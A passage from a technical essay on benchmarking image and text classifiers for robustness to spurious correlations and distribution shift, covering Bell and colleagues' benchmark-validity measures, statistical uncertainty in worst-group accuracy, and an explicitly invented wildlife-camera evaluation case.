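Running OODSelect on held-out ID images would also help. A shortcut can fail on a minority of the training distribution too, as the background does for the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. If the ID X-rays contain an equally large subset with a negative correlation, the problem is neglected groups in general and has little to do with the new hospital.

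The team recommends testing new methods on the selected subsets. Weaker models do better on these subsets by design, so a model can raise its subset score just by becoming worse on the ID data. The team's other recommendation, that methods should improve both the average and the subset score, is therefore essential.

### Are reversed correlations rare in use?

If natural shifts mostly show accuracy on the line, perhaps shortcuts that help in training and hurt after deployment are rare, and most users can choose the model with the best ID accuracy. A benchmark that requires the correlation to reverse would then test an unusual case, and researchers might have to return to artificial data to build it. Some researchers go further and argue that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on average after the shift.

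Salaudeen and colleagues reply that benchmarks collected from the real world can carry the same bias in both training and test data. If most nurses in both are women, a model that infers occupation from gender will do well on average in both but keep failing on male nurses. This example is a strong argument for reporting results by group, but it isn't evidence that shifts often reverse correlations, because it involves no shift.

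In an interview with Stanford HAI, Salaudeen gives a narrower reason. He objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use, and says models need more robustness to spurious correlations in critical situations. A rare failure can justify a test if its consequences are serious enough. The pneumonia classifier is a plausible medical case, but the clearest evidence came from training data that Zech and colleagues had altered, so it doesn't show how often such shortcuts arise by accident in hospitals.

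Counting benchmarks can't settle how common reversals are. The datasets in WILDS and Wild-Time were selected because models lose accuracy on them, and accuracy can fall without a reversed correlation, as the second row of the Colored MNIST table shows. The frequent appearance of the line is therefore weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless in use, and the inverse patterns that Teney and colleagues found don't show that such patterns are common.

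Whether a benchmark should break the linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy depends on the claim it has to support. An agency that wants the best classifier for new camera sites needs test sites like its own. If ID and OOD accuracy have a strong positive linear relation there, the agency can compare models on the labelled pictures it already has. Researchers who claim their method removes spurious correlations need a test on which using them lowers the score. For question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) checks for shortcuts more directly, by comparing OOD results with specific failures already documented in existing models, without inferring a shortcut from the slope of a line.

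## Checking a benchmark and choosing a set

A plot of ID against OOD accuracy examines one benchmark at a time, but researchers can also compare benchmarks with each other. Two benchmarks that test the same property should favour the same methods, and Bell and colleagues found that they often don't. DFR, for example, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. In the published worst-group accuracies that the study compared, results on those two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Published results on WILDS showed similar disagreement.

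Chance may explain part of this. *BenchBrowser* (2026) points out that small test sets limit how closely two rankings can agree. If half the variance in each set of scores were noise, two benchmarks that measured exactly the same thing would show a correlation of only about 0.5. Bell and colleagues rule out saturation, because the methods' scores spread about equally on both benchmarks (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points). But noise also spreads scores, so the similar spreads don't rule out chance. Still, noise alone is unlikely to turn real agreement into a clear negative correlation.

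A difference between the shifts is a better explanation. Every group in Waterbirds has training images, but Yang and colleagues, who published the scores, list none for the smallest group in NICO++. A method that gives more weight to rare groups can't help a group with no training images. The two benchmarks therefore test partly different abilities, and an average over both would hide this.

### Three requirements

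Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of robustness to spurious correlations:

1. **ERM failure.** ERM must do worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to fix. The measure is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups. Group accuracies of 99%, 80%, 60% and 95%, for example, give 15.3 points.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies.
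3. **Convergent validity.** A benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones. Bell and colleagues correlate its scores with those on each other benchmark, then fit a line to see how fast the correlation falls as the benchmarks become less similar. A steeper fall counts as better.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 AI benchmarks, treats the second half of the last requirement as a separate property called discriminant validity. It cites an earlier finding that scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with bias. A robustness benchmark would have a similar problem if its scores mostly reflected how good a network is overall.

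### K, a measure of how much the shortcut hurts

To decide which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues train the same network twice. One copy, $M_{\text{ERM}}$, gets ordinary training. The other, $M_{\text{RW}}$, gets a reweighted loss in which each example counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group. On Waterbirds, this gives a landbird on land a weight of $4795/3498 \approx 1.4$ and a waterbird on land a weight of $4795/56 \approx 86$. They then compare how well the two models predict the correct labels $Y$ of the worst test group from its images $X$:

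$$K = \log\frac{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

A high $K$ means that the worst group does much better once training discourages the shortcut. As written, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all the images in the group, which could easily give values in the hundreds. The published values lie between −0.47 and 2.39, so they appear to be per-image averages. The examples below assume that they are, and use natural logarithms and invented probabilities. "Typical" means the geometric mean over the group.

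| Example | Typical probability of the correct label, reweighted | Same, ERM | Ratio | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM relies on a strong shortcut | 0.75 | 0.20 | 3.75 | 1.32 |
| The shortcut matters little | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Reweighting does harm | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.625 | −0.47 |

The more common measure, mutual information between the label and the spurious feature, captures only how often the two occur together. $K$ also depends on how easily the network learns each of them. If random noise replaces the Waterbirds backgrounds, the mutual information stays the same, even though no network can use the background any more. In tests by Bell and colleagues, $K$ fell as they added noise to the backgrounds and rose as they added noise to the birds or strengthened the correlation. $K$ became less reliable when they flipped some of the group labels at random.

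$K$ has a weakness that these tests don't address, which is that it measures confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose that both models classify eight of ten images correctly with a probability of 0.9. On the other two, the reweighted model gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 and ERM gives it 0.001. Then

$$K = \tfrac{2}{10}\,(\ln 0.3 - \ln 0.001) \approx 1.14,$$

which is close to the value for Waterbirds, although both models have an accuracy of 80%. An overconfident ERM model can therefore look like one that relies on a shortcut.

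### Which benchmarks fail

Bell and colleagues evaluated established benchmarks and two new ones, Citybirds and AvP. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. In AvP, the task is to classify pictures as animals or plants. The spurious feature is the continent, Asia or Europe, which a network can hardly detect. The table gives most of their results. The last column is the slope of the fitted line with its sign reversed, so a value of 0.41 means the correlation with other benchmarks falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$.

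| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
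| ImageNetBG (objects on changed backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| AvP | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (logical relations between sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

They conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements and that AvP and MultiNLI fail only convergent validity. They don't state a cut-off for any of the measures. MetaShift passes on discriminative power with 2.95 and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16, so the cut-off must lie between them, but we can't tell whether a new benchmark that scores 2.5 would pass.

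Two of these verdicts rest on weak evidence. ImageNetBG has no background labels in this test, so its "groups" are its classes. The small spread shows that ERM recognizes all nine classes about equally well, but little about whether misleading backgrounds cause errors. MultiNLI consists of text, and Bell and colleagues say that $K$ can't be compared between a language network and an image network. Yet they compute MultiNLI's convergent validity score by comparing its $K$ with those of the other datasets, most of which contain images.

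Including Citybirds probably also raises the score of Waterbirds. The two have the same $K$ and nearly the same construction, so their results should agree closely, which makes both fitted lines steeper. Adding a near-copy of any other benchmark to the comparison would raise that benchmark's score in the same way.

The measures also require group labels, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes popular benchmarks for covering few spurious correlations and for assuming that researchers already know the groups and features. Bell and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to CelebA, which passes their checks. They hold that nobody should use it for benchmarking because it reduces gender to two categories that annotators assigned by appearance.

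### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues turn their measure into a recipe for someone with a new dataset:

1. Train an ERM model and a reweighted model on the new dataset, and calculate $K$.
2. Among the valid benchmarks, find the one with the nearest $K$ for the same type of network.
3. Use the method that has the highest worst-group accuracy on that benchmark.

They tested it by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset. They also tried Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, with 42 kinds of object and geographic regions as groups. The alternatives were to choose the method with the best average over all benchmarks (GroupDRO) or over only the valid ones (ReSample, which shows the network rare groups more often). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

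| New dataset | Best on all benchmarks | Best on valid benchmarks | Nearest benchmark | Best on nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | CheXpert | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | Citybirds | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | Waterbirds | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | Waterbirds | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | Colored MNIST | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | MetaShift | 35.56 |
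| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | Citybirds | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | NICO++ | 59.25 |
| Average | 71.5 | 72.3 | – | 71.8 |

Bell and colleagues report that the recipe gave the best result on five of eight datasets, including a tie on NICO++. Its largest gain over the better alternative was 1.1 points, on Waterbirds, where the nearest benchmark was a near-copy of that dataset. On MetaShift, it scored 7.7 points below ReSample, a loss larger than all its gains combined. Averaged over the eight datasets, choosing by the valid benchmarks did slightly better than choosing by the nearest one, but the valid-benchmark scores seem to include the new dataset's own, which would give that method an unfair advantage.

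The choice of nearest benchmark can also depend on tiny differences in $K$. CheXpert has a $K$ of 1.35, and Waterbirds and Citybirds both have 1.32. Bell and colleagues took Citybirds as the nearest, which led them to the method ReWeight, while Waterbirds would have led them to LISA. They found that $K$ hardly changed with the training settings, with correlations above 0.9 between the original and recalculated values. This supports the difference between MetaShift and CelebA, but it doesn't guarantee the order of two benchmarks whose $K$ values differ by 0.03.

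Accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 58.65% to 59.25%, and Bell and colleagues take its low $K$ as a sign that spurious correlations are not its main difficulty. They ask whether methods against spurious correlations are the right way to reduce the Western bias of image models. Practitioners may find $K$ most useful when it is low, because a low value is a reason to look for another cause before trying another of these methods.

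### How much of a gap is chance

If a model classifies a share $p$ of a group correctly, its measured accuracy on $n$ test images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 80% on a group of 100 images, the standard error is 4 points, so the 95% interval is about ±8 points. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* lists the test groups for its versions of Waterbirds, MetaShift and NICO++. The table also includes the blond men in CelebA.

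| Test group | Images | 95% interval at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes in dim light (NICO++) | 113 | ±7.4 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 180 | ±5.8 |
| Cats with shelves (MetaShift) | 201 | ±5.5 |
| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 642 | ±3.1 |
| Landbirds on water (Waterbirds) | 2,255 | ±1.7 |

An interval of ±1 point would take more than 6,000 images in the worst group alone.

Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If $b$ images are right only under one method and $c$ only under the other, the difference has a standard error of

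$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The recipe's gain of 1.1 points on Waterbirds is about 7 of 642 birds. If the two methods disagreed on 50 birds in that group, the interval would be ±2.2 points, so even this gain could be due to chance. Readers need the models' individual predictions to make this calculation, so a table of accuracies isn't enough.

The scores on NICO++ are even less certain. The three scores that appear in the table or determined its choices are 33.33% for GroupDRO, 35.56% for ReSample and 37.78% for Focal, a method that concentrates on difficult examples. These match 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45, as three training runs on a group of 15 images would give. If the scores were produced that way, Focal beat ReSample by one correct answer across the three runs, and the recipe chose Focal for Dollar Street because of that difference.

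A worst-group score is also biased downwards, like the worst-year score on Yearbook. With four groups of 100 images and a true accuracy of 80% in each, the worst group would score about 76% on average. NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, which makes 360 groups with about 49 test images each. With the same true accuracy in each group, the worst would score about 63%. Worst-group accuracies from datasets with very different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable.

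None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs. Bell and colleagues trained each method three times and found that LISA did best on Waterbirds, whereas DFR did best in the published scores they started from. Someone choosing between methods should test both.

### A learned alternative to the recipe

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, criticize the recipe for covering only spurious correlations and for requiring training runs on the new dataset. They train a small network, the selector, to recommend a method from a description of the data. For each training set, the description includes:

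- the share of examples whose label and spurious feature match;
- the imbalance between classes;
- the imbalance between values of the spurious feature;
- how easily a network can detect the spurious feature;
- the number of examples and the size of the input.

For the first three, 0.5 means no shift. Waterbirds would score about 0.95, 0.77 and 0.74, which are the shares of its training birds that match their backgrounds, are landbirds and appear on land, respectively. These scores separate three things that $K$ combines into one number.

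To train the selector, Jiang and Teney resampled datasets such as CelebA and CivilComments into many smaller ones with different mixtures of shifts. They then tested five methods on each: ERM, GroupDRO, two ways of balancing the groups by resampling, and an adjustment that favours rare groups. They report that the methods the selector chose had significantly lower worst-group error on unseen datasets than any single method used on all of them.

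They count every method within 5 points of the best as equally suitable, partly to keep noise out of the selector's training data. By that standard, the three strategies in the table above differ enough to matter only on MetaShift, where the recipe did worst.

The selector is also limited because Jiang and Teney assume that new shifts resemble those in its training data, and mostly assume that the spurious feature is labeled. Their worst-group measure covers combinations of known labels and features, so it doesn't directly show performance at a hospital or camera site that supplied no training data. No one seems to have independently replicated either approach. Both are better for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice.

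### A hypothetical choice: wildlife cameras next winter

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A wildlife agency has labelled pictures that 80 cameras took between October 2023 and March 2026. In December 2026 it will put cameras at 20 new sites, and it wants a classifier that finds lynx among deer, foxes and empty frames.

The agency first writes down what will change, using the types of shift that Yang and colleagues distinguish.

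| Expected change | Type of shift | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds that no training picture shows | Attribute generalization | Cameras held out completely |
| More snow and more night pictures than in most training data | Attribute imbalance | A full winter of test pictures |
| Lynx appear in only 1% of pictures | Class imbalance | Separate scores for each species |
| Two rocky sites supply 70% of the training pictures of lynx | Spurious correlation | A test that changes only the background |

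The same staff will label the new pictures by the same rules, so the agency expects no concept shift. It doesn't know how many lynx are at the new sites, so it avoids any test that assumes lynx appear in a fixed share of the pictures.

The agency's own pictures suit the main test better than any public benchmark. The agency assigns 56 cameras to training, 8 to validation and 16 to testing. It splits by camera because pictures of one passing animal look nearly the same, and a random split would put some of them in different sets. Training uses pictures taken up to September 2025, and the main test uses pictures from the following winter at the 16 test cameras. The agency chooses settings using only pictures from the 8 validation cameras in the winter before the test winter.

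It also tests the three easier combinations of site and date. For the training cameras in the earlier winter, it holds out whole days from training. The table shows the share of lynx pictures the model recognizes.

| | Winter 2024–25 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras | 85 | 80 |
| Held-out cameras | 74 | 62 |

The score drops 5 points with the later winter alone, 11 with the new sites alone, and 23 with both. A test that changed only the site or only the date would have underestimated the drop. Both columns cover a winter, so the change of year isn't mixed up with a change of season. Part of the drop may still come from harder pictures. The agency can estimate how much by adding some pictures from the held-out cameras to the training data, as in WILDS.

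The agency can't tell from the main test why the model misses lynx at new sites, so it also runs a background test. It cuts 200 lynx out of its pictures and pastes each one into empty frames from other places, matching the season and time of day.

| Background | Lynx recognized |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 84 |
| Another frame from the same camera | 82 |
| A camera absent from training | 74 |
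| A training camera with many deer and no lynx | 61 |

Pasting alone lowers accuracy by 2 points, and an unfamiliar background lowers it by another 8. Accuracy is 13 points lower at the deer site than at the unfamiliar one, even though the network saw the deer site in training. This is good evidence that the network associates that site with deer. If it recognizes 34 lynx only at the unfamiliar site and 8 only at the deer site, the interval for this 13-point difference is about ±6 points. The agency uses the result to decide what to fix, for example whether to collect lynx pictures from more sites. It doesn't use the result to predict next winter's accuracy, because the real pictures won't contain pasted lynx.

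**Public benchmarks.** The agency uses iWildCam to draw up a shortlist of methods and pretrained networks, because it also tests on new cameras and scores rare species separately. It gives less weight to Terra Incognita, which has only four locations. It rejects these sets:

- Office-Home and PACS, because no camera will send it clip art or paintings.
- Camelyon17, because its main change is the colour of stained tissue.
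- CelebA and the original Waterbirds, because their test groups all occur in training, while the agency's main problem is new sites.
- The average score on ImageNet-C, because most of its corruptions match no expected change. Artificial snow could serve as a cheap extra check.

The agency could calculate $K$ for lynx away from the two rocky sites, but calculating it for the new cameras wouldn't be useful, because a group from a new camera has no training images to reweight. The agency instead trains ERM and two methods from its shortlist on its own data.

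Even if models with higher accuracy at familiar cameras also do better at the held-out ones, the agency shouldn't conclude that the models ignore backgrounds. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that many datasets with this pattern contain no harmful shift in a spurious correlation.

**Uncertainty.** The held-out cameras supply 300 pictures of lynx in the main test, which suggests an interval of about ±4.5 points at 80% accuracy. But the pictures come from only 40 visits, and a model that misses one picture from a visit will often miss the rest. If each visit has $m$ pictures and the correlation between results within a visit is $\rho$, the effective number of pictures is roughly

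$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m = 7.5$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the 300 pictures give about as much information as 61 independent ones, and the interval grows to ±10 points. Differences between sites add more uncertainty. The agency therefore resamples its 16 test cameras with replacement 1,000 times, recalculating the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores give an interval that accounts for both visits and sites.

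**The report.** Recognizing more lynx can also mean raising more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, the lowest share of correct answers among a model's predictions of any class. In 100,000 pictures with 1,000 lynx, a model that recognizes 80% of the lynx and mistakes 1% of the other pictures for lynx would raise 990 false alarms and find 800 lynx, so more than half its detections would be wrong. The agency's report should therefore give:

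- the cameras and dates in each part of the data, with the number of pictures, visits and cameras for every species;
- the pretrained network, the rule for choosing settings, and any use of unlabelled pictures from the test cameras;
- ERM's results with the same network and the same amount of tuning;
- precision and recall for each species in all four combinations of site and date;
- the score at the worst camera and the number of animals behind it;
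- the interval from resampling cameras and the spread over several training runs;
- the background test, separately from the main result.

Yang and colleagues found that when group labels are unavailable, choosing the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst class works surprisingly well. The agency can do this because it knows the species in its validation pictures, even if nobody has labeled the backgrounds.

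Once the new cameras are running, the agency should label a random sample of their pictures, including those the classifier marked as empty. Lynx appear in about 1% of pictures, so the agency would need to label about 10,000 to get 100 with lynx, enough to estimate the share the classifier misses to within ±8 points. It would need more if many of the lynx pictures came from the same visits. A few hundred labelled pictures are enough to reveal many false alarms, but contain too few lynx to estimate how many the classifier misses.
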